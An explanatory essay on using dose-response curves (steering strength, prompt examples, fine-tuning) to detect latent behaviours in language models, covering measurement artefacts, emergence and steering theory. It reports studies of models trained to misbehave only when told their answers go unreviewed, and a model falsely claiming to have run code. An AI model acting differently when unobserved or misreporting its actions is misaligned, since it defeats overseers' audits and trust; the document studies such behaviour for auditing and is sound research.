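# Dose-response curves as evidence about latent dispositions in language models

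## What is a dose-response curve, and what could it say about a disposition?

A dose-response curve is a graph of how an effect changes with the amount of its cause. Pharmacologists plot pain relief against milligrams of a drug, and toxicologists plot deaths among test animals against the concentration of a poison. Researchers who study large language models now plot the frequency or strength of a behavior, such as flattering the user or giving dangerous advice, against the strength of a push toward it. They hope to learn from the curve's shape about the model as it was before the push, including tendencies that ordinary testing misses.

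### Two models that look alike until someone pushes

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tested this hope on pairs of models built from Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters. They trained one model in each pair to misbehave only when its instructions stated that nobody would review its answers. One of these models failed to mention obvious dangers, another endorsed bad reasoning, and another stopped partway through its tasks. The other model in each pair, the control, learned to behave well whatever its instructions said. The researchers then tried ten known prompting attacks on every model, drawing 100 answers per attack. The attacks elicited misbehavior at indistinguishable rates from the models trained to misbehave and from the controls.

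Next they trained all the models a little further on 450 blatant examples of the bad behavior with no mention of review, updating only a random 5% of the trainable parameters. In all five pairs, the model with the hidden behavior learned it faster than its control. For most behaviors, the gap between the two models was widest when the team trained 3 to 10% of the parameters. With too few, neither model learned anything, and with too many, the control caught up.

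The prompting attacks may have missed the difference partly because they sampled too few answers. Suppose one model misbehaves once in a thousand answers and another once in a billion. A tester who draws a hundred answers from each will see nothing wrong in the first model about nine times in ten, and will almost certainly see nothing wrong in the second. Drawing more answers would help here, but not in every case.

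Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a small model on English and Korean text, then trained it to copy the output probabilities of a model that had seen only English. The two ended up agreeing almost perfectly on text in both languages. When the researchers then trained both on Korean, the model that had already seen Korean learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random parameters and copied the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only one. No amount of sampling at dose zero, before the Korean training, would have separated these models, because their probabilities already matched. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, make the general point that a latent capability and an absent one can look the same when only demonstrated behavior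 is compared.

### Logits, log-odds and the logistic curve

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. For every token in its vocabulary the model computes a score, the logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If z_i is the logit of token i, then

p_i = exp(z_i) / (sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j).

Only the differences between logits matter, since adding the same number to all of them changes nothing. When just two answers compete, say "yes" and "no", the formula shrinks to

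p(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_yes − z_no))).

The difference z_yes − z_no is the log-odds of "yes", or the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance, and log-odds of −7 mean about one chance in 1,100. Each increase of one unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

Now suppose that every unit of dose adds the same amount, b, to log-odds that start at a. The probability of the behavior is then

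p(dose) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b × dose))),

which is the logistic curve, a smooth S. Its flat early stretch can mislead. The log-odds rise steadily from the very first unit of dose, but while they remain far below zero the probability hardly moves. Three invented models make the consequences easier to see.

| Dose | Model A (a = −7, b = 1) | Model B (a = −14, b = 1) | Model C (a = −14, b = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
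| 0 | 0.09% | 0.00008% | 0.00008% |
| 4 | 4.7% | 0.005% | 0.25% |
| 7 | 50% | 0.09% | 50% |
| 10 | 95% | 1.8% | 99.8% |
| 14 | 99.9% | 50% | over 99.9% |

All three models would probably pass a hundred-question test at dose zero. At dose 7, models A and C misbehave equally often, although A was about a thousand times more likely to misbehave at dose zero. A researcher who measured only dose 7 could not tell whether a model was more likely to misbehave from the start or responded more strongly to the dose. B and C behave identically at dose zero but differ in their sensitivity to the dose, as in the situation that Lee and colleagues created.

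### Four kinds of dose

A language model processes input text through a stack of layers to produce logits. Each layer works on activations, lists of numbers that represent the text at that stage, and adds its result to a running total called the residual stream. Researchers can change this stream directly. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyzes a method in which the experimenter collects activations on prompts that express a concept and on prompts that do not, averages each set, and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a steering vector, v. While the model runs, the experimenter replaces the activations h with h + αv. The dose is the multiplier α, called the steering strength.

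The number of examples in the prompt is another dose. Language models tend to continue patterns in their input, so a prompt full of rude replies makes another rude reply more likely without changing the model's parameters. Many-shot prompting uses dozens or hundreds of examples. The number needed to produce a behavior should depend on the prior odds, meaning how likely the model is to produce that behavior, relative to its alternative, with no examples in the prompt.

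The remaining doses are applied during fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. The experimenter can vary the amount of data, the share of it that shows the behavior, or the number of training steps. Kane and colleagues also varied the fraction of parameters free to change, which limits what a given number of steps can do.

Steering and prompting leave the model's parameters unchanged, so the original parameters must produce any behavior that appears. That is some reason to trust these methods as probes of the original model, though a long prompt or a strong steering vector can add a lot of information of its own. Fine-tuning changes the parameters, so a behavior that appears afterward may come entirely from the training.

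### Reading the shape

Pharmacology's terms for dose-response curves also work well for steering. A hypothetical graph plots the share of flattering answers against steering strength from 0 to 10. The share stays near zero up to strength 3, the threshold, and then rises quickly. The steepness of the rise is the slope. The share passes 40% at strength 5 and peaks at 80% at strength 7. This peak is the efficacy, the largest effect that any dose produces. Potency is how small a dose produces half of the maximum effect, which here is a dose of 5. Above strength 7 the share falls, reaching 30% at strength 10, and this decline is called turnover. If human writers flatter in, say, 20% of such answers, then everything above 20% is overshoot, a response beyond the naturally occurring level.

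Potency and efficacy can vary separately, and the distinction matters for latent behavior. In experiments by Kane and colleagues, the controls caught up with the models that had a hidden behavior once enough parameters were free to change. The hidden behavior had made the models respond to a smaller dose but had little effect on their maximum response. Comparing only the tops of the curves would have missed this difference in potency.

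The shape of the curve also depends on what the experimenter plots. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved, for a simplified model, that the probability of most individual tokens rises to a peak and then falls as steering gets stronger, while the probability of the target concept as a whole rises along an S-shaped curve. So the same intervention can produce a curve that peaks and then falls on one graph but not on another. Some thresholds also come from the scoring method.

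### What a gradient proves

Outside pharmacology, the best-known use of dose-response curves is in epidemiology, where they help to determine whether an exposure causes a disease at all. The British medical statistician Austin Bradford Hill made the classic argument in *The Environment and Disease* (Hill, 1965), which lists nine viewpoints for judging whether an association is causal. The fifth is the "biological gradient", which he illustrated with smoking. Lung cancer killed 0.07 per 1,000 non-smoking doctors each year, compared with 0.57 per 1,000 of those who smoked 1 to 14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 for 15 to 24, and 2.27 for 25 or more. Any explanation other than tobacco would need a feature of life that rises with the number of cigarettes smoked, and such a feature should be easy to find. Hill thought the case would have been weaker, though not necessarily lost, if heavy smokers had died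 from lung cancer less often than light smokers.

Bradford Hill did not treat the gradient as proof. He wrote that none of his nine viewpoints could bring "indisputable evidence", and he required none of them. Later epidemiologists have grown more doubtful. In *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues (2020) point out that a third factor can easily produce a gradient. For example, tuberculosis may rise with alcohol consumption because both rise with overcrowded housing. A real cause can also fail to show a smooth gradient, as with allergens that act only above a threshold.

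Experiments on language models avoid the overcrowding problem because the experimenter sets the dose. If flattery rises with the steering strength α, the steering caused it. But other things also grow with the dose. A larger α pushes the activations further from those that occurred in training, whatever the vector's direction, and a prompt with more examples is also longer. The curve alone does not show how much of the effect comes from the content of the vector or examples and how much comes from these other changes.

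Epidemiologists address this kind of doubt with a negative control, an outcome that the exposure should not affect. Shimonovich and colleagues suggest head lice as a control for drinking, since if drinking seems to cause lice, something is wrong with the analysis. Kane and colleagues ran a related check on Gemma3-27b-it, an open Google model that expresses apparent distress in long conversations. They trained it on distressed answers, on answers in modern Greek, and on answers full of references to birds. Training 5% of the parameters brought out about as much distress as training all of them, while the Greek and the bird references needed at least 25% to match full training. (In a separate comparison with other models, the figure for distress was 15 to 25%.) A response specific to one behavior is hard to attribute to general disturbance.

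Even a well-controlled gradient does not identify the mechanism. Hill accepted this, since a doctor can tell people to stop smoking without knowing how smoke damages a lung. But to tell whether a disposition was latent, we need to know the mechanism. We would expect a rising curve whether the push brought out an existing tendency or created one gradually.

### Dispositions that come in degrees

A glass on a shelf is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Philosophers have long argued about what it means for a thing to have a tendency it isn't showing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) gives the simplest analysis, which is that an object is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if someone struck it.

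The counterexamples to this analysis fit language models surprisingly well. A glass wrapped in packing material is still fragile, though it would survive a blow, because the packing masks the disposition. Safety training may mask a model's tendencies in a similar way. In a second counterexample, a dead electrical wire is attached to a device that senses an approaching conductor and makes the wire live before contact. The wire would conduct if touched, yet it is dead until the test begins. Philosophers call such a device a fink, and heavy fine-tuning can act as one by creating the tendency that the experimenter set out to detect. In a third, a styrofoam dish is not disposed to break when struck, but a neighbor tears it apart whenever he hears the sound of a blow. Strong steering might likewise fill an answer with words that a grader counts as anger, even though the model has no angry tendency.

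A single conditional also can't represent degrees of a disposition, which matters for curves. It is either true or false, but one glass can be more fragile than another. Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, proposed that an object is disposed to break when dropped if it would break in a suitable proportion of the possible droppings. On this account, a sturdy concrete block that would shatter only if it landed on one particular corner at exactly the right angle is not fragile, because it would break in so few of them. Vetter, in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, added that a plate that breaks in 99% of droppings is fragile even if no single dropping is certain to break it. This point applies well to language models, which sample their answers at random from a probability distribution.

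The proposal has a weakness, which is that nobody has a principled way to weigh or count all possible droppings. Any statement about how often a model lies has the same problem, because somebody has to choose the prompts. Also, a proportion measures how widely a disposition shows, whereas a dose-response curve measures how easily it shows as the push grows. A disposition that shows in few cases can still be easy to bring out. On ordinary prompts, the trained models of Kane and colleagues showed the behavior only in a narrow range of cases, rather like the concrete block with one weak corner, but a light round of training spread it far beyond that range.

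### Elicited or installed?

When a behavior appears after a push, the push may have elicited it, meaning the model already had the basis for it, or installed it, meaning the model lacked that basis. Donoway and colleagues call these eliciting and teaching, and measure the difference in bits of information absorbed during training. The difference matters for safety, they explain, because people with little data and computing power may be able to elicit a latent capability, while teaching one from scratch presents a higher and more predictable barrier. It also matters to auditors, because if their fine-tuning installed the behavior, its appearance is no evidence about the model they were asked to examine.

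The size of a dose may not be a reliable guide to whether training elicited a disposition or installed it. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained models on chess games but withheld the training signal for every reply to a check, when a player must rescue the king. When they restored the signal, the models reached a set level of skill with at most 0.10 to 0.78% of the data that a fresh model needs, or 3.1 to 7.5% counting a short warm-up that contained no replies to check. A rule that small doses elicit and large ones install would classify this as elicitation, even though nobody had trained these models to answer a check before then.

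The models already had a good deal of related chess knowledge. Even before the signal returned, one of them ranked the legal replies almost as well as a fully trained model did, but it also put about half of its probability on moves that ignored the check. The first million tokens of restored training sharply reduced that probability and left the ranking of the legal replies unchanged. The training seems to have drawn on an existing ability to choose among replies and taught the model much of the rule that a reply is compulsory. So part of the basis for a behavior can be present before a model is trained on it.

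Marosi and Antal also tried a scrambled rule that a fresh model finds just as hard as the true one. Their chess models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data to learn the scrambled rule, so their advantage on the true rule came from knowledge relevant to check, not from a general readiness to learn. Kane and colleagues' most striking result involves Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, another open model, which sometimes claims to have run code that it had no means of running. When training could change only 5% of the trainable parameters, this behavior reached 0.64 of its level under unrestricted training, while lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs both reached 0.00. The model may have had a latent tendency to make such claims, and an earlier search had found prompts that trigger them. But claims of running code may simply be easier for it to learn than angry outbursts, and Kane and colleagues did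 not match the three behaviors for difficulty the way Marosi and Antal matched their two rules. The paired models are better evidence because the models in each pair were trained on the same behavior with the same examples and differed only in their earlier training.

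## When does the way behavior is measured create a threshold?

A graph of behavior against dose can show a threshold even when nothing inside the model changes suddenly. For example, if a model's log-odds of giving a dangerous answer start at −8 and rise by 1 with each unit of dose, the graph is a straight line on a log-odds scale. Suppose a researcher draws 50 answers at each dose and counts the dangerous ones.

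| Dose | Log-odds | Probability | Chance that 50 answers include no case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8 | 0.03% | 98% |
| 2 | −6 | 0.25% | 88% |
| 4 | −4 | 1.8% | 40% |
| 6 | −2 | 12% | 0.2% |
| 8 | 0 | 50% | almost 0 |
| 12 | 4 | 98% | almost 0 |

The odds of a dangerous answer grow 55-fold between doses 0 and 4, and by the same factor between doses 4 and 8. But about one time in three, the researcher will find no dangerous answers at doses 0, 2 and 4, then about 6 at dose 6 and 25 at dose 8, and could easily conclude that the behavior begins at around dose 5.

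Part of the flat early stretch comes from the logistic curve itself, and more sampling would not remove that part. The small sample adds to the flatness because low rates can be measured as zero. The lowest nonzero rate that 50 answers can show is 2%, which is above the true rate at dose 4. To have a 95% chance of seeing the behavior at least once, the researcher would need about 165 answers at dose 4 and about 8,900 at dose 0. The top of the curve can also be misleadingly flat, because further increases in dose may keep adding to the log-odds but barely change the probability once it is near 100%.

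### Scoring rules with thresholds of their own

Pass-or-fail scoring can make a curve even steeper. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) analyzes a test that a model passes only if it gets every token of an answer right. If each of L tokens is right with probability p, and the errors are independent, the chance of passing is p^L. With five tokens, raising p from 50% to 80% to 95% raises the pass rate from 3% to 33% to 77%. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real errors aren't independent, but the approximation resembled their data. Similarly, if a safety test counts sabotage only when an agent completes all five steps of a plan, a model that becomes steadily more willing to take each step will seem to start sabotaging rather suddenly.

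Applying a cut-off to a judge's scores can also create a threshold. Researchers often ask a second language model, the judge, to rate each answer from 0 to 100, and then count answers above some cut-off as harmful. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states that the share of scores above a cut-off can change sharply even when the distribution of scores shifts smoothly. Suppose the average harm score starts at 30 and rises by 5 points per unit of dose, while the scores of individual answers vary around the average with a standard deviation of 5. With a cut-off of 60, the share of harmful answers is 2% at dose 4, 50% at dose 6 and 98% at dose 8. With a cut-off of 45, the same jump is centered on dose 3.

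Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced such a jump in small networks that compress and reconstruct images. The reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the team instead counted the images whose error was below a chosen cut-off, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly.

A cut-off can still be the right choice for some purposes. A half-finished exploit may be useless to an attacker, so the danger may begin only at the cut-off. But that threshold comes from what attackers need, and it doesn't show that anything in the model changed abruptly.

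### The dispute over emergent abilities

Schaeffer and colleagues were replying to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. The "dose" was scale, and every point on the graph was a different model, but the measurement problem was the same. On a test of short arithmetic problems, for example, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation, then jumped at 13 billion parameters. The scores of Google's LaMDA models jumped at 68 billion.

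Wei and colleagues had already considered strict scoring as an explanation. On six tasks they also measured cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the correct text, and found that it improved even among small models whose scores were flat. They thought strict scoring was an incomplete explanation, partly because scores also jumped on many classification tasks, where answers can't earn partial credit.

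The reply was that classification has its own cut-off. A multiple-choice question usually scores 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under this rule or exact matching. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when they used the Brier score, which is based on the squared error of the model's probabilities. GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with model size when they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, and a larger test set showed that even the smallest models did better than chance. They concluded that some reported cases of emergence were products of the analysis, but did not rule out emergence.

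Later work found weaknesses in this reply. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, criticizes the score used to screen for jumps, which compares the total change with the typical change between neighboring models. Under this score, four models with results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would not count as a case of emergence. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and plotted their performance against pre-training loss, which is average cross-entropy on the training text. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, the models scored no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and improved after that. The probability of the correct option, which has no cut-off, had the same turning point. The Brier score improved earlier, but a model can improve its Brier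 score just by spreading its probability more evenly over the wrong options.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, followed individual training runs of Pythia, a family of small open models. On simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped from one saved checkpoint to the next, at different times in different runs. A steady rise in log-odds can also produce a jump in probability, so the jump alone is not decisive. But the team also took attention patterns, which determine how much each position in the text draws on earlier ones, from the checkpoint after the jump and imposed them on the checkpoint before it. This recovered most of the missing performance, so the jump did correspond to a specific change inside the model. The models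 had at most 410 million parameters, and larger ones may learn differently.

By November 2026 the dispute had narrowed. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains only some reported jumps, and that researchers still can't say in general which jumps reflect a change in a model's internal mechanisms.

### One response that grows, or many that flip

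Suppose the share of harmful answers rises from 10% to 60%. Every prompt may have become more likely to draw a harmful answer, or half of the prompts may have gone from never drawing one to always drawing one while the rest did not change. Toxicologists face the same ambiguity with poisons. Bliss (1935), in *The Calculation of the Dosage-Mortality Curve*, assumed that each animal has an individual lethal dose, the smallest amount that will kill it. An experimenter usually can't measure this directly, because any given dose also kills the animals that would have died from less. Under this assumption, the S-shaped mortality curve shows the share of animals whose lethal dose is at or below each dose given. Its steepness shows how much the animals differ from one another, but does not show how gradually the poison acts within one animal.

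Bliss's method, probit analysis, estimates the distribution of thresholds from the percentages killed at each dose. It assumes the thresholds follow a bell curve, usually on a logarithmic scale of dose. The experimenter converts each percentage into a number of standard deviations from the mean and adds 5 to avoid negative numbers, so 50% becomes 5 and 95% becomes 6.645. If the assumption holds, these values form a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the dose. The line gives the median lethal dose and the spread of the thresholds. Finney and Stevens noted that the same problem arises in tests of explosives.

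Yes-or-no data can also be explained without individual thresholds. In *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dose–Response Assessment of Human Health Effects*, Chiu and Slob (2015) describe an alternative in which each animal has its own probability of a response, such as a tumor, at each dose. They consider it uncertain which explanation is correct even for cancer. This is easier to study in language models, because a researcher can give the same model the same prompt a thousand times. With ordinary random sampling, each prompt has its own probability of a harmful answer, which can change smoothly with dose. If the researcher makes the model always choose its most probable token, the answer to a yes-or-no question instead flips at the dose where its log-odds cross zero, so the same model can show a step.

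The units can also be whole training runs. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) randomized part of a small Qwen model and retrained it on news text mixed with MMLU questions, using 80 different random seeds for each mixture. With 5% MMLU data, nearly all the runs scored close to zero because they had not learned to give answers in the required format. With 10%, the runs split into one group near zero and another at or above chance, which is 25% accuracy. With more than 20%, all 80 runs scored around chance or higher. The two groups at 10% also appeared in the loss, so the scoring rule had not created them. The average accuracy at that dose would fall between the groups and describe few of the models.

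Averages over runs can even fall for this reason. In a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found ranges of model size over which larger models had lower average accuracy because fewer of their runs succeeded, even though the average among successful runs kept rising.

### What happens when different prompts are averaged

If a model's responses to 100 prompts each switch from harmless to harmful at a single dose, with ten switching at dose 1, ten more at dose 2, and so on up to dose 10, the share of harmful responses rises in a straight line by 10 percentage points per unit of dose, though no individual response changes gradually. *Why the Same Dose of Botulinum Toxin A Is Less Predictable*, a theoretical paper, similarly argues that near-step responses in individual patients produce a shallow curve for the group when patients need different doses. A language model's training loss may fall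 smoothly for a similar reason. Baherwani and colleagues favor the view that the smooth fall is the sum of many small skills, each learned abruptly at a different time.

Averaging S-shaped curves from individual prompts can produce a shallower curve. Suppose the prompts' starting log-odds vary around −8 with a standard deviation of 3, and each rises by 1 per unit of dose. The average curve is only about half as steep at its midpoint as any single prompt's curve. At dose zero, the average rate is about 1.2%, compared with 0.03% for the typical prompt, because a few susceptible prompts produce most of the cases. A rate of 1.2% corresponds to log-odds of −4.4, far above the typical prompt's −8. To estimate the typical starting point, a researcher therefore has to convert each prompt's rate to log-odds before averaging.

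Opposite trends can cancel out in an average score. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, divided the 14,042 questions of MMLU into ten groups by difficulty and tested 56 models. As models grew, performance on the easiest questions rose, fell and rose again, while performance on the hardest fell and then rose. The early trends roughly offset each other, so the overall score stayed flat until both groups were improving, then rose sharply. One of the hardest questions asked what heat "doesn't flow from", and smaller models preferred the answer that would have been right without the "doesn't". Wu and Lo sorted the questions by how well the smaller models did on them, which may have exaggerated the contrast between the groups, but performance within the groups still changed while the average stayed flat.

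### Word repetition in child-scale models

An experiment in Cacioli's *Repetition Without Exclusivity* (2026) shows how an average can differ from its parts. Cacioli trained 45 very small language models, with 2.9 to 33.5 million parameters, on about four million words of speech addressed to children. The models came in three sizes and three lengths of training, with five seeds for each of the nine combinations. The test text introduced two familiar objects, such as a cup and a book, then named one of them zero, one, two or three more times. Cacioli measured the log-odds between the two nouns, which is how much more probable the repeated noun was than the other as the next word, on a logarithmic scale. With this measure, neither a cut-off nor the compression of low probabilities can explain the result.

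More repetition produced more priming on average in all nine cells, but a steep average slope did not guarantee that individual cases rose consistently. In the cell with the largest models and the longest training, the average slope was 1.07 per repetition, but priming rose at every step in only 12 of 25 cases. In the cell with the smallest, least-trained models, the average slope was 0.58, and priming rose at every step in all 25 cases.

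Four values in random order would rise at every step only about once in 24 times, so 12 of 25 is still far above chance. But the 25 cases are five noun pairs in each of five models, which makes them less informative than 25 separate items. Cacioli doubts that the reversals are noise, because they became more common with longer training at every model size and mostly came after the first repetition. He suggests that parents do not repeat one noun forever, and that the better models had learned to expect a change of topic. This is plausible, but he did not test it directly.

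### Checks to demand of a dose-response curve

The theory of steering strength already predicts an S-shaped rise in the probability of a concept, so that shape is weak evidence of a threshold in the model. A sharp bend in the log-odds is better evidence, so it helps to see the curve on that scale. For one-word answers, researchers can often compute the log-odds from the logits without sampling. For longer answers, they have to estimate the log-odds from counts, and it helps to report the judge's raw scores and the results at several cut-offs.

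Researchers should show curves for individual prompts alongside the average, including in experiments that vary the share of harmful training data. If there are too many curves to print, it is useful to add the share of prompts past a given level. *Characterizing heterogeneous single-cell dose responses computationally and experimentally using threshold inhibition surfaces* illustrates this with four simulated populations of cells. Their average curves were practically indistinguishable, but the populations were easy to tell apart in plots of the share of cells past a threshold.

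Low doses need the most samples, although researchers often divide their samples evenly across doses. Zero in 50 answers is compatible with a true rate of almost 6%, and zero in 1,000 with one of about 0.3%. Confidence intervals on these zeros would let readers see whether the flat part of a curve is really flat.

Fine-tuning experiments also need several seeds at each dose. Models trained on Zhao and colleagues' 10% mixture fell into two groups, so someone who trained only one model could have placed the threshold above or below 10%, depending on which group it fell into. Sampling more answers from that model would not have corrected the mistake.

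## Why does behavior follow an S-shaped curve as steering gets stronger?

At moderate strengths, each extra unit of steering adds a roughly constant amount to the log-odds of the target concept, and softmax turns this linear increase into an S-shaped probability curve. Taimeskhanov and colleagues explain mathematically why this happens and predict where the pattern should fail.

### Building a steering vector

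Suppose an experimenter wants to steer a model toward joy. She records its activations at a single layer, usually near the middle, on joyful texts and on other texts. If the activations average (3, 1) on the joyful texts and (1, 1) on the others, the steering vector v is the difference, (2, 0). Real vectors contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. She then gives the model a new prompt, whose activations at that layer are h = (0.5, 3). Steering at strength α = 1.5 replaces them with h + αv = (3.5, 3), which the later layers take as input.

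An earlier method, Activation Addition, made its steering vector by subtracting one prompt's activations from another's. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) used a dataset of contrasting pairs and added the vector at every token position after the prompt. Taimeskhanov and colleagues used 500 texts in each set and added the vector at every position of the prompt.

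The choice of texts matters because the subtraction keeps every difference between the two sets. In the main experiments of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the positive texts contained a definition of the concept followed by first-person example sentences. The negative texts were whatever the model produced from an empty prompt. A "joy" vector built this way may also contain first-person style. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes more generally that an estimate from limited data can pick up other factors that occur alongside a concept, even when the model represents that concept as a direction.

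Steering strength also has no natural unit. Doubling the length of v halves the α needed for the same effect. Taimeskhanov and colleagues plotted token probabilities at strengths up to about 200 with their ordinary vectors, and up to about 2,000 after rescaling the vectors to a standard length. Saying that one model responds at strength 5 and another at 50 means little without the lengths of the vectors and of the activations they were added to.

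### A language simple enough to solve

The theory concerns a much simplified language model. Its vocabulary is split into non-overlapping concepts of equal size, such as lowercase, uppercase and Greek letters. Each context contains tokens from only one concept, though the next token may come from another. A token z has probability a_z after contexts of its own concept and a smaller probability, b_z, after all others. The model gives each context a vector h and multiplies it by a matrix W to get the logits. It has no attention or normalization, and its predictions match the probabilities in its training data exactly. Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that real contexts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely match a neat list of tokens.

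The central quantity is M(z), the average of log p(z) for a token z over the positive contexts minus its average over the negative contexts. The paper calls it the token's log-odds, although it compares the token's probability in two kinds of context, not with the probability that a different token comes next. If "laughter" has a 2% chance of coming next in each joyful (positive) context and a 0.5% chance in each negative one, its M is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.4.

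Since the logits are Wh, steering changes them to Wh + αWv, so every logit moves at a constant rate. For a perfectly trained model that rate is M(z), apart from a constant that softmax ignores. The steered probability is therefore

p(z, α) = p(z) × exp(αM(z)) / (sum of p(z′) × exp(αM(z′)) over all tokens z′).

At strength 1, steering multiplies the weight of "laughter" by 4, and at strength 2 by 16, before softmax rescales the weights to add up to 1. Tokens in the target concept always have a positive M, and all other tokens have an M of zero or below.

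### Three tokens competing

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, with logits 3, α and −3 + 2α and M values 0, 1 and 2. The second and third tokens belong to the target concept.

| Strength α | First token | Second token | Third token | Concept as a whole | Log-odds of the concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | 4.7% | 0.2% | 5.0% | −2.95 |
| 2 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 33.5% | −0.69 |
| 3 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 0.69 |
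| 4 | 9.0% | 24.5% | 66.5% | 91.0% | 2.31 |
| 6 | 0.2% | 4.7% | 95.0% | 99.8% | 6.05 |

The second token's probability rises from 4.7% to 33% and then falls back to 4.7%, although steering favors it throughout, because steering favors the third token more. In general, a token's probability changes at the rate p(z) × (M(z) − average M), where the average weights each token by its current probability. Steering keeps raising this average because it moves probability toward tokens with a high M. Each token's probability rises until the average passes its M, and then falls. In the example, the average starts at 0.05 and reaches 1, the second token's M, at strength 3, which is where that token's probability peaks.

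The first theorem holds for any vocabulary. As steering gets stronger, tokens with the highest M always become more probable, tokens with the lowest M always become less probable, and every other token's probability rises to a single peak and then falls. Tokens outside the target concept peak at a lower strength than tokens inside it, and some of those peaks are at negative strengths.

The second theorem covers the concept as a whole. Its log-odds at strength α equal r + ν(α), where r is the log-odds before steering and ν(α) is the total gain. The gain grows at a rate equal to the average M inside the concept minus the average M outside it. Converted back to probability, this gives

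average change per token = (tanh((ν(α) + r)/2) − tanh(r/2)) / (2 × number of tokens in the concept).

The function tanh is the logistic curve rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The formula alone barely constrains the curve's shape, since some choice of ν would fit any curve that stays between 0 and 1. The theorem adds constraints by proving that, for the target concept, ν always increases and its slope never exceeds the gap between the highest and lowest M in the vocabulary.

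That slope can vary. In the example, it starts near 1, when the second token makes up most of the concept's probability, and approaches 2 as the third token's share grows. So even the log-odds of a concept can bend upward with no change in how the model works, because some of its words respond faster than others. The bend can be sharper when their rates are further apart.

### Other concepts and general performance

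If all the tokens of a concept outside the target have a lower M than every other token, the concept's probability falls steadily as the strength rises. If its tokens include neither the highest nor the lowest M, its probability goes to zero at both extremes of steering, positive and negative. Between those extremes its probability can temporarily rise, so some side effects of steering may appear at moderate strengths and vanish at high ones. The paper's prose describes concepts of this second kind as returning to their unsteered probability at the extremes, but the theorem and its proof both give zero.

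The third theorem concerns cross-entropy, the measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text. For small strengths, the increase is approximately

½ × Σ π_j × Var_j(M(Z)) × α²,

where π_j is the share of training examples that have context j, and Var_j(M(Z)) is the variance of M among the tokens that follow that context. There is no term in α alone, because a perfectly trained model already sits at the minimum of its loss, and a small step in either direction from a minimum costs very little. Halving a small dose cuts the damage by about three-quarters.

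This formula is accurate only when the steering strength is near zero. If the three-token model had learned its starting probabilities from data, the formula would predict an increase of 0.007 at strength 0.5, close to the true 0.008. At strength 3 it would predict 0.24, but the true increase is 0.89. In *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024) found a quadratic trend in the cross-entropy (the logarithm of perplexity) of real models. The effect of steering on the concept was roughly proportional to α until the outputs became incoherent. At small doses, the effect on the concept therefore grows faster than the cross-entropy, which helps explain why moderate steering can work.

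### When the vector drowns out the prompt

Real transformers normalize their activations before each block of computation and again before computing the logits, rescaling them to a standard length and keeping only their direction. With h = (0.5, 3) and v = (2, 0), steering at strength 100 gives (200.5, 3), which points almost exactly along v. A different prompt with h = (−4, 1) gives (196, 1), which points almost the same way. Later layers can't restore the difference between the prompts, because each one receives a normalized input and can add only a limited amount.

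Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that as the steering strength α grows, the logits approach what the model's output matrix would produce from the normalized steering vector alone. In that limit, a request for a recipe and a request for legal advice lead to the same distribution over next tokens. At α = 200, the most likely tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" for a vector toward joy, and "murderous" and "deadly" for a vector toward evil.

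The far end of a steering curve is therefore weak evidence of how the model tends to behave in any particular context. If one model levels off at 95% and another at 70%, the difference may come from how their output matrices convert the two vectors into words. Cross-entropy also levels off at the far end, since predictions that ignore the text can't get much worse.

### Tests on eleven models

The team tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network with nine million parameters to Qwen 3 with eight billion. They chose twelve concepts, including joy, depression, evil, lying, sycophancy and mathematics. For each steering strength, they took 12 prompts, sampled 32 completions, and used Gemma 3 12B to judge whether the concept was present.

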